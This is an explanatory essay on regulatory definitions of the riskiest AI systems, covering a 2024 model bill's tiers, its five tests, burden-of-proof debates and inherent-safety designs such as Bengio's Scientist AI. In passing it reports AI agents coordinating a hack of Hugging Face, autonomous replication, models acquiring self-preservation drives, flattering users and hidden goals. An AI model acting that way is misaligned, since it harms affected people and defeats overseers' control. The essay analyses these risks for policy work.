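# How regulation could define "extremely high-concern" AI systems

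## The 2024 model bill that named an "extremely high-concern" tier

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems into four risk categories, the highest of which is "extremely high-concern". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, drafted the act as a model for members of the United States Congress, and it never became law. The act reserves its strictest rules for the highest category but leaves the definition to an agency it would create. That agency would consider five things: whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there is mathematical proof that the system is aligned (that it reliably acts as its developers and users intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, to replicate without human help, or to accelerate research dangerously.

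Governments had already begun to set extra requirements for the most powerful models, often called frontier models. They usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act places special requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26. Developers can count compute, but it is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that it may track danger poorly. The executive order therefore also defined these models by ability. As the legal research group LawAI describes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, it covered models that perform well at tasks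 posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Center's drafters used compute to define the lower tiers and capability to define the higher ones.

### The Center and its template

The Center started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. Its stated mission was to urge Congress directly and openly to pass strong AI safety legislation. The Center announced the bill in its *Release* of 9 April 2024 and listed its main parts: a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration; definitions of the risk levels; monitoring of AI hardware; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers; and whistleblower protections.

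Much of this resembles a plan that the company Gladstone AI had produced a few weeks earlier for review by the State Department, though it did not represent the department's views. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposed five "lines of effort". The fourth called for Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and issue licences, and to add a liability regime and emergency powers. The Center wrote in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), its introduction to the bill, that the draft "corresponds to Line of Effort 4", but that it did not agree with every suggestion in Gladstone's 284 pages. Both documents also avoid setting permanent numerical thresholds. Harris and colleagues worked through an example regime based on how long an outsider would need to train an equivalent of GPT-4 from scratch, but expected regulators to set their own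 thresholds.

### From low concern to high concern

This account of the bill's provisions relies on *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz reproduces the definitions of the three lower tiers in what appears to be the bill's own language. He paraphrases the duties attached to the tiers and everything about the highest one, so the wording of those parts may differ from the bill's.

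The bill defined a low-concern (Tier 1) system as one with no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. The initial threshold for this tier was a final training run of less than 10^24 operations. Developers of these systems would presumably have had no obligations to the agency.

Tier 2, medium concern, was for systems with a small chance of acquiring at least one capability that could pose such risks. The drafters had in mind a system that turns out somewhat more powerful or less well controlled than expected, and so speeds up the development of bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents. At first, any system at or above 10^24 operations fell in this tier unless it met the criteria for a higher one. Before training, the developer had to register a plan stating who would train the system and where, the most compute they would use, the system's purpose, and its final scores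 on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) chosen by the agency. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for scores before training had begun. Perhaps the drafters wanted forecasts, which would fit a later section where an applicant's record of predicting capabilities counts towards a permit. During training, the developer had to test the system every month. If it reached 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, it became high-concern, and the developer had to stop training and report to the agency.

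Mowshowitz thought the 10^24 line too low. *Data-Centric AI Governance* estimates that several models of the time were above it: Qwen-72B, an openly released Chinese model, at 1.3 × 10^24 operations, Anthropic's Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24, Meta's Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24, and OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.2 × 10^25. These were ordinary commercial and open models, some way from being able to build a weapon. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a year later about 30 public models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26. But crossing the line brought only registration and monthly tests, and the drafters called the number an initial one.

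A system was classed as high-concern, or Tier 3, if it had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier of AI development. The second criterion requires no evidence of danger. The drafters included it because frontier systems pose "important threats that are not yet fully understood". Under this criterion, the threshold rises as AI advances, so a model could be high-concern in the year of its release because no better model existed.

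High-concern systems needed permits, meaning the agency's permission before the developer could act. There were four kinds:

- A hardware permit covered one specific collection of machines, and a substantial addition meant a new application.
- A training permit covered one system with the features declared at the outset.
- A permit for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, allowed its holder to possess one particular set.
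- A deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a specific set of users.

Under the bill, a panel of three randomly chosen officials, called AI Judges, would decide each permit application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. An applicant who lost could go to an appeals board and then to the courts. A fast-track form of less than two pages was meant for specialised uses such as fraud detection, weather forecasting and self-driving cars. Training a system after the agency had refused a permit would be a felony, and Mowshowitz puts the prison terms for felonies under the bill at 10 to 25 years.

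The panels would score applications against lists of considerations. For deployment, these included evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, and plans to monitor it, shut it down if needed, and stop later changes, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data) or plug-ins, from making it more dangerous. The panel would also weigh the danger that the system could advance AI capabilities itself, or survive, replicate or spread on its own, along with direct catastrophic risks such as bioweapons and hacking. Mowshowitz liked the list but disliked the scoring, because a developer might spend a fortune on training with no way to know what total score would be enough. He would have turned more of the items into plain requirements.

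Mowshowitz also pointed out that models with openly published weights fail most of the list. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot monitor it or switch it off, and other people can train the alignment out of it. The drafters had told the agency to weigh the risks and benefits of open models without automatically approving or rejecting them, but he did not see how an open model could be high-concern and still pass.

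### Section 9 and the five tests

Each step up to this point had a trigger that someone could apply, at least provisionally. Compute moved a system from low concern to medium, and a benchmark score moved it from medium to high. For the step from high to extremely high the drafters supplied no trigger at all. Under section 9 the agency would have to define an "extremely high-concern AI system" within 12 months of the act's passage, and to settle the requirements for deploying one within 30 months. In doing so, on Mowshowitz's paraphrase, it should take into account:

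1. whether the architecture is fundamentally safe;
2. whether there are mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned;
3. whether the system is "inherently unable" to assist with weapons of mass destruction;
4. whether there is a specific finding that it is inherently unable to replicate autonomously;
5. whether there is a specific finding that it is inherently unable to accelerate scientific or engineering progress enough to pose national security risks.

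In these five tests, "architecture" means the basic design of the system, as opposed to the training or filters that developers add to it. A system replicates autonomously if it obtains computing resources and runs more copies of itself without human help. "Inherently" requires more than good behaviour, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain the knowledge, and a determined user may get it out.

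The tests are considerations for the agency to weigh. The paraphrase leaves unclear whether they determine which systems enter the tier or which may leave it for deployment. It also leaves unclear who would make the "specific" findings in the fourth and fifth tests.

Every test except the first has a milder counterpart in the deployment list for high-concern systems. For that list, the developer offers evidence of robust alignment under plausible conditions, whereas the second test refers to mathematical proof. The high-concern panel weighs how great the danger of replication is, while the fourth test is whether replication is impossible for the system. The fifth test is also broader than its counterpart because it covers science and engineering, not just AI research. The top tier therefore differs from the one below mainly in its standard of assurance, which replaces questions of degree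 with yes-or-no questions.

If Congress had passed the bill on the day the Center announced it, the definition would have been due in April 2025 and the deployment requirements in October 2026. For up to eighteen months, a developer could have known that a system was extremely high-concern without knowing the requirements for deploying it. Presumably the ordinary high-concern permits would have applied in the meantime, or the agency would have refused permission.

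### Five answers of no

Mowshowitz answered no to every test. He qualified the first two answers because someone might find a new and better architecture, or the research programme of David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, which aims at proofs of safety, might succeed in a way Mowshowitz did not expect. He thought a system might pass the three tests of inability only if it was not very capable. He argued that the agency would then have misclassified it, since a system that cannot do any of these things should not have caused extreme concern.

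So he read section 9 as a formal way of saying that beyond certain thresholds, to be set later, nobody may create or deploy an AI system any time soon. He did not object. One idea he thought central to "any sane regulatory regime" was that at some level of capability no one knows how to proceed safely, and developers should stop. He answered no to the last three tests because he assumed that dangerous capability is what puts a system in the tier, not because he was predicting what evaluators would find. His negative answers to the first two depend on the state of research and could change with it.

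His complaint was about what he called the price, meaning how burdensome a rule is and at what point it starts to apply. The drafters had, in effect, written "TBD" for this, so no one reading the bill could tell whether the line would be far too strict, far too lax, or some of each. He asked for at least a "for-now suggested definition", even if no existing system came close to meeting it, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar blanks in their own safety frameworks. The complaint is fair, since the drafters had been willing to set 10^24 and 80% as starting values and let the agency revise them. They could have done the same here, and even a poor provisional number would have given critics something to correct.

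Mowshowitz judged the draft "forceful, flawed and thoughtful" overall. He considered it serious work, but thought it asked for too much too soon in places and left too many decisions to the agency without guidance. An acquaintance of his, experienced at getting things done in politics, called it "a very good v1" and objected mainly to setting up a new agency when an existing one could do the work. Harsher critics attacked the breadth of the agency's powers and called the scheme unconstitutional. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* counted at least 50 or so measures without precedent in federal law and thought that enforcing the bill would almost certainly do more harm than good.

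### The 2025 rewrite and the end of the Center

The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. The announcement does not mention tiers or the five tests. Instead, it describes an act that would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems and would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI with limited applications. Before deploying a covered system, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophic outcomes were adequate. A federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand further safeguards before issuing a permit.

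"Adequate" is very different from "inherently unable". Green-Lowe explained that the Center wanted a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. He wrote that the policies could not guarantee safety or permanently prevent anyone from deploying a superintelligent system, though they would probably catch many of the more careless mistakes of the next few years. He also reported that congressional staff tended to respond to talk of a ban or a pause on superintelligence research with blank stares and soon end the meeting, while mandatory audits won the Center further invitations. A tier that no system could leave would have been hard to sell to the same people, though he was not writing about section 9. The Center's page *Model Legislation* (2025) described even the softened version as "relatively ambitious" compared with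 what Congress was discussing, and yet "something like the minimum" needed to protect humanity.

After the rewrite, Green-Lowe publicly appealed for donations, warning that the Center would have to close within 30 days if none came. The Center did close, and a former staff member, in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, gives lack of money as the immediate cause. The former employee blames both funders, for setting too high a bar for advocacy, and the Center itself, for hiring too quickly and losing two founding members to disagreements about direction. In about two years, the Center's staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers. At the time of writing, the former employee knew of no other advocacy organisation that was still drafting and revising such legislation.

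## Two readings of the five tests: entering the tier or leaving it

A regulator can test an AI system for two purposes. An entry test determines whether the system belongs in the top tier, where the strictest rules apply. A clearance test applies to a system already in that tier, and its developer may deploy the system only if it passes. The European Union's AI Act separates these two purposes. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley et al., 2024) explains that the act classifies the most powerful models and attaches a separate set of obligations to each class.

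According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase, section 9 of the model bill listed the same five considerations for both entry to the tier and clearance to deploy, so each can be read either way. If replication is an entry test, a system that can copy itself goes into the tier. If it is a clearance test, a system in the tier may be deployed only if it can't copy itself.

### Which tests suit which purpose

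The three inabilities are natural entry tests because the tier exists for systems that cause extreme concern, and a system that cannot help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself or speed up research dangerously gives little cause for it. They are odd as clearance tests because the agency would put a system in the tier for having dangerous abilities, then let it out only if it lacked them.

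The architecture and proof tests, by contrast, make sense for leaving the top tier but not for entering it. Hardly any software comes with a mathematical proof of alignment, so if lacking one put a system in the tier, nearly everything would be there, including ordinary spam filters. But passing either test gives a reason to trust a system that is able to do harm.

On the most sensible reading, therefore, dangerous abilities bring a system into the tier, and a safe design or a proof gets it out. The drafters may have intended this, though nothing in the paraphrase confirms it, and it is not the only workable arrangement. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for deploying a system into four groups: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Inability is a ground for clearance there because the argument can start from any advanced system, including one that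 nobody has yet found dangerous.

### Was the system misclassified?

Mowshowitz's remark that the agency must have misclassified any top-tier system that passes the three inability tests depends on four premises:

1. Systems enter the tier only because of dangerous capabilities.
2. The three capabilities on the list are the only ones that count.
3. The agency knew what the system could do when it classified it.
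4. The system's capabilities have not changed since.

If all four hold, he is right, but each of them can fail.

The agency might instead define the tier by extending the high-concern tier's frontier criterion upwards. That criterion requires no evidence of dangerous capability. Mowshowitz relied on the tier's name, which is fair evidence of what the drafters wanted but gives an agency little guidance for writing a definition.

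The second premise is the weakest, because the list leaves out cyberattacks, which the drafters mentioned even for medium-concern systems. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes how hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Those agents could act on their own, but a model that only found software flaws and wrote attack code for people to run might pass all three inability tests and still be extremely worrying.

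The third premise fails whenever a regulator classifies systems by a stand-in such as training compute. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform about as well. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required the developer to leave a margin for safety and to allow for modifications after training. Legislators later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", which describes it better, because a model that qualified had not been misclassified. It met the criteria for coverage and was exempted because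 it lacked hazardous capabilities.

As for the fourth premise, a developer might remove a capability after classification, for instance by retraining the model without certain biological data. Mowshowitz could reply that the changed model is a new system, which never belonged in the tier. The bill partly supports him, because it required a new permit after any substantial change.

His remark therefore holds for a tier defined by tested ability in weapons, replication and research, where it is nearly true by definition. If the tier is instead defined by compute or by nearness to the frontier, passing the inability tests is an ordinary way for a system to leave it.

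### Three rules and three invented systems

The paraphrase also leaves open how the agency should combine the results. Suppose a system gets one point for each test it passes and needs *k* points out of five to stay outside the tier (on the entry reading) or to be cleared for deployment (on the clearance reading). Then *k* is 5 if every test is required and 1 if any one is sufficient. If the tests are factors to weigh, the agency chooses *k* and may also give some tests more points than others. Three invented systems show how much the outcome depends on which rule the agency uses.

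The narrow protein-structure model predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It cannot copy itself, but it might help someone design a toxin, so it fails the weapons test if any assistance counts. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Stanford researchers used AI-assisted biological design to engineer viruses that attack bacteria, and that such work raises biosecurity questions. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, has proposed restricting the training of narrow systems on the most worrying dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The protein model also speeds up biology, but it is arguable whether it does so by enough to threaten national security.

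The general predictor answers questions on any subject but has no tools, so it cannot run code or send messages. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, worried that a developer could train a powerful model for a narrow task and end up with broad abilities, because the best way to predict supply and demand may be to forecast the future of the whole planet. Economic forecasting was on the bill's fast-track list. The predictor could answer questions about weapons and suggest which experiments would work. It cannot replicate as built, but someone could connect it to tools, so the result depends on whether "inherently" covers later modifications.

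The frontier agent plans its own work, writes code and runs it on machines connected to the internet. It fails every test.

None of the three comes with a proof of alignment. As *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) explains, a proof of safety would need a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical statement of what counts as safe, and a way to check one against the other.

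| | Protein-structure model | General predictor | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe architecture | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Proof of alignment | No | No | No |
| Unable to assist with weapons | No | No | No |
| Unable to replicate | Yes | Until someone adds tools | No |
| Unable to accelerate research dangerously | Arguable | No | No |
| Points | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Result if all five are required | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
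| Result if any one is sufficient | Free | Free if either doubtful answer is yes | Blocked |
| Result if the agency weighs them | Probably free, with conditions | Could go either way | Blocked |
| Result if inabilities govern entry, and design or proof governs clearance | In the tier; free only if the agency accepts its architecture | In the tier; free only if the agency accepts its architecture | In the tier and blocked |

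Requiring a system to pass all five tests would block the protein model because it lacks a proof, and would also block the spam filter unless another entry test had already excluded it. Requiring a system to pass only one test is worse. The protein model would be cleared because it cannot copy itself, which has no bearing on whether it can help with a toxin. A tool built to design pathogens would be cleared for the same reason.

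Weighing the tests gives the most reasonable results, but the agency would have to use judgement, and a developer could not easily predict the outcome. If every test earns equal points, the scores of the protein model and the predictor overlap, so no pass mark reliably separates them. Mowshowitz objected to the bill's scoring of permits partly because he did not want officials to reason that a system "checked off 7 boxes out of 10" and so deserved a permit. Splitting the list is more principled, but it still puts the protein model in the tier until someone decides how much assistance with weapons is too much.

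### Who has to prove it

On the entry reading, a system normally starts outside the tier and the agency has to show that it belongs inside. On the clearance reading, the developer has to show that the system may leave. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so the choice of reading matters most for the inabilities. One successful demonstration proves that a system can do something, but after any number of failures a better attempt might still succeed.

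Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, a set of proposals for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, criticised AI companies' voluntary "responsible scaling policies", under which companies test their models for dangerous capabilities as they build larger ones. Miotti argued that this presumes a system to be safe until auditors show otherwise, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to provide evidence of safety before they proceed. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes the same practice in industries with mature risk management. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends making developers responsible for demonstrating safety, and adds that they might compete to make the most convincing case.

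Developers also hold most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that because the relevant design and training choices are "locked inside" a few companies, developers should face strict liability, which means a victim need not prove negligence or a defect. A regulator can demand documents that a victim never sees, but it would still need the developer to explain them.

SB 1047 put the burden on developers, and business groups objected. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the requirements "infeasible". The Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, complained that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they had begun to test it. This objection is strong against a determination made before training, when there is no finished model to examine, but it does not apply to a test before deployment. The bill's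 supporters later stressed how little it would prohibit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill created no licensing regime and banned the use of models only in extreme cases of unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The right to appeal also affects the burden. Mowshowitz thought the model bill was backwards in giving rejected developers further chances. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst mistake there is convicting an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here would be letting a dangerous model through. He would have preferred easier requirements and fewer attempts to meet them.

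### When nothing can pass

A rule that lets developers deploy a system only after it passes a test amounts to a ban if no system can pass. Mowshowitz understood section 9 this way. Even milder tests might have the same effect. Miotti suggested, for example, that a developer might have to know every fact its model has learned, or show that defeating the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He then conceded that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

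Such a ban covers only the activity the test controls, so if the test applies to deployment, a company can still train the model and use it internally unless another rule stops it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommends considering licences for development partly for this reason, and partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. The effect of a ban also depends on what happens to a system that fails the test. A top tier that gives developers no other way to proceed is much harsher than SB 1047, under which a developer who could not claim the exemption could still proceed by following safety protocols.

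Without a stated standard, a developer may not know whether it faces a ban or a test it could still pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". According to the group's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, the administration had effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily.

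Some proposals explicitly ban systems instead. Miotti proposed two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, developers would have to show that their systems were safe. Above the higher one, initially 10^24 operations, nobody outside a single international project could build a system, whatever evidence they offered. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also prohibit training above 10^24 operations, and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, already exceeds this limit, at about 4 × 10^24 operations.

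Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefer a halt over licensing because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. An official cannot judge an application if no one knows what good evidence would look like. They also want developers to stop before training a dangerous system, because once it exists, governments must also control its use. They accept that a halt would give up useful capabilities and that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies.

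Even this ban could be lifted under some conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring years of success on alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. No company can meet these conditions by improving its own model, because they concern the whole field and the public. Under a clearance test, a developer can apply for its own system as soon as it has the evidence.

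The main argument for a conditional ban is that it gives developers a reason to work on safety and lets them release a safe system without waiting for the rest of the field. It also limits the harm to research. *Frontier AI Regulation* would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and warns that excessive rules could hold back work on reliability and safety. But a conditional ban also gives companies a reason to invest in systems they may never be allowed to release, and then to lobby for an easier test.

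Legislators can combine flat bans with conditional ones. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes flat bans on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and would allow other development only with a robust safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. But a condition does not always make a ban more acceptable to its opponents. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the policy analyst Ball argued against the proposal of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Ball had earlier said that he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the requirement to prove safety first because he did not see how existing research could continue under it.

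## Safety that comes from the architecture

Under the first of the five tests, the agency would consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe. "Fundamentally safe" has no settled meaning in AI, but engineers who design chemical plants and nuclear reactors have argued over a similar phrase since the 1970s. They distinguish between a design that removes a hazard and a safeguard that contains it. In AI, a filter on a chatbot's answers is a safeguard. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data removes the hazard, but it does so by changing the data rather than the architecture.

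### Removing a hazard or containing it

In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England leaked and exploded. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid under pressure because each pass through the process converted little of the raw material, so most of it had to go through again. Kletz responded to the explosion with a 1978 lecture, "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers calls the lecture the first clear and concise discussion of inherently safer plants in *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*.

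Kletz's advice was to use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form, or eliminate the dangerous equipment or operation altogether. In one of his examples, manufacturers purify helium by passing it over very cold carbon. If the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon soaks up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel purifies helium less efficiently, but it cannot burn, so there can be no explosion. Ammonia can be made milder by diluting it with water. At 19%, it will not boil into a large toxic cloud if it escapes, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*.

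Kletz also warned against confusing inherent safety with passive safety. A water spray is active protection against fire, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that does not burn.

Reactor cooling is the best-known example of passive safety. Most water-cooled reactors need pumps to prevent overheating. At Three Mile Island, the American plant that had a serious accident in 1979, water could not circulate by convection because the core was only slightly lower than the steam generator and loops in the pipes filled with steam. Kletz reports that better layouts let convection remove heat equal to 25% of the reactor's full load, more than the 6% or so that usually remains after a shutdown. But the core still produces that heat, and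 a broken pipe could stop the flow.

In *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves "inherent" safety for cases where the designer has eliminated a specified hazard through the choice of materials and design concept, so that no later change can make it a danger. A plant with nothing combustible in it is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. The IAEA describes this as deterministic safety, as opposed to safety that is merely very probable. It advises against calling a whole reactor inherently safe, because any reactor of practical size contains radioactive products, leftover heat and other hazards that no design removes.

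Two of the IAEA's drafting rules would also suit an AI agency. First, anyone who understands a component should be able to tell quickly whether it fits the definition, without computer models or disputed assumptions. Second, the definition must not be so loose that someone could have called Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe before their accidents. The phrase "fundamentally safe" breaks both rules because it names no hazard. The agency could largely fix this by stating which hazard the architecture has to remove.

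### What a safe design earns from regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encourages inherent and passive safety but does not require it. In its *Policy Statement on the Regulation of Advanced Reactors* (2008), the Commission expects new reactors to protect the public at least as well as existing ones, and lists natural circulation among the means it would like designers to use. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked the Commission to turn these expectations into binding design criteria, but the Commission declined. A designer who relies on an inherent or passive feature still has to test it, show that it interacts acceptably with the rest of the plant, and keep several barriers against a release of radiation.

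Regulation can be lighter in places for designs with the features the Commission listed. The Commission wrote that the number and nature of its requirements may depend on how far a design has those features. For example, according to *Regulatory Treatment of Nonsafety Systems in Passive Advanced Light-Water Reactors*, reactors with passive safety systems also have active systems as a first line of defence, and the active systems need not meet every criterion for safety-related equipment.

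Chemical regulation went further for a short time. A 2024 Environmental Protection Agency rule required refineries and chemical manufacturers to look for safer technologies (EPA 2026). Plants that had a recent accident, were close to another plant in these industries, or used hydrofluoric acid in a refinery process also had to adopt at least one practicable passive measure or an equally protective combination of other measures. In February 2026, before the compliance date, the agency proposed to drop nearly all of this and keep only the initial analysis, for new processes. It estimated that the duty to adopt measures would cost $168.7 million a year and would have to cut the cost of accidents at the affected plants by at least 60% to pay for itself, and it knew of no data suggesting such an effect.

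An architecture test applied only at deployment would come too late to influence an AI system's architecture, because the developer would already have paid for an expensive training run. Refineries that use hydrofluoric acid face a similar problem. The EPA accepts that potentially safer alternatives exist and that refineries have used them successfully, but modifying or replacing an existing unit can cost up to $900 million. A company choosing a design for its first unit does not face that cost.

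Both regulators still review the rest of a plant when its design is safe. If passing the model bill's first test were enough for clearance, AI developers would get more credit for architecture than reactor designers do.

### Narrow systems, oracles and bounded services

A narrow system is designed to do one kind of task, so it lacks breadth. The most famous example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which biologists have used for years. It predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot plan a cyberattack. But narrowness does not reduce hazards within the system's own field, which is why the protein-structure model in the previous section had trouble with the weapons test. Narrowness also does not come mainly from the architecture. Chatbots and protein-sequence models can both use the transformer, a type of neural network, and they differ in what their developers trained them on.

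A system that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, has no means to act. ChatGPT was close to this when OpenAI released it in 2022, because it couldn't browse the web or run code. OpenAI added both abilities the following year without a new kind of model. Like the general predictor of the previous section, an oracle can give dangerous advice even without tools. It may also have goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and that developers strengthen this tendency when they reward answers for pleasing human raters. Flattery of users is a mild, easily observed example. They add that earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, which in Kletz's terms adds protective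 equipment but leaves the hazard in place.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. One service might translate a document, another might design a circuit, and others could develop new services. This design has no single system with open-ended, long-term aims. Drexler's main argument is that people could get the benefits of general AI this way, so they would not need to build such a system.

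Individual services of this kind, such as translation and speech recognition, are common. Nobody has shown that an economy of them can replace general agents, and the leading companies have built general models that they sell for every purpose. The boundaries between services can also fail, as they did between the isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face. The attack does not refute Drexler's proposal, because those were general agents rather than the services he describes. But an inspector would have to examine how the services work together as well as each one alone.

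### The Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for an architecture without goals is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a non-agentic system, one that does not plan or pursue goals, and that would be "trustworthy and safe by design". Bengio then founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

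The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out the design in three stages. The developer first rewrites the training data so that most text appears as a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. Only measurements, proofs, executed computations and the like appear as facts. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes a report that a certain person said so. This is meant to make the model explain what people write instead of imitating it.

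The developer next trains a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and all the data. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, the predictor's output *Q*(*y* | *x*) should be close to *P*(*y* | *x*, data). The predictor can estimate this probability directly, or it can first generate possible explanations, estimate how probable each one is, and average over them.

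The developer must never reward the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The developer fixes the training data in advance and may choose between saved versions of the model only by how well they do on those data. If a forecast changes the world, the developer may add the result to the data for a later training run, but may not use it to train or select the current model. A predictor trained this way can forecast that a lie would work without having been rewarded for lying.

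In the last stage, deployment, ordinary software called a scaffold sends questions to the predictor and controls how the answers are used. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability that releasing it would cause a specified harm. If that probability is too far above what it would be with no answer, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Hidden goals could still arise by accident, and the central theorem of the paper limits how likely this is:

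probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here a predictor is dangerous if it would cause a given serious harm with more than a set probability, even behind the safety check. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group whose members fit the training target equally well, before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Hypothetically, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

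Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many wrong answers that fit together, such as a long series of false assurances that a plan is safe. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. A critic can reply that a capable network might develop an internal planner whatever its developers reward. Bengio and colleagues answer that the planner would either show up in the explanations the model generates or require a coordinated set of errors, which the training penalises. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. The theorem's value therefore depends on how small *C* and *R* are, and so far only arguments support the claim that they are small.

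The design does not meet the IAEA's definition of inherent safety even for the one hazard it addresses, because that definition requires the hazard to be impossible and the theorem shows only that hidden goals are improbable. The design fits Kletz's more modest phrase, "inherently safer", much better, though Kletz cautioned that such designs do not guarantee absolute safety. An agency would have to decide which of the two standards "fundamentally safe" means, because the best available candidate meets only the weaker one.

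The paper gives requirements for rewriting the data but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Later in July 2026, LawZero announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to help train and evaluate "core components" at scale. The Scientist AI has a detailed safety argument and a funded team, but it lacks the years of use that AlphaFold and ChatGPT have had with much weaker safety arguments.

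### When software turns a predictor into an agent

The standard objection to safe predictors is that anyone can turn one into an agent with a short program. Suppose someone wants to achieve a goal *G*. The program lists the available actions, asks the predictor for the probability of *G* after each one, and carries out whichever action scores highest:

chosen action = the *a* that maximises *Q*(*G* | *a*, *x*)

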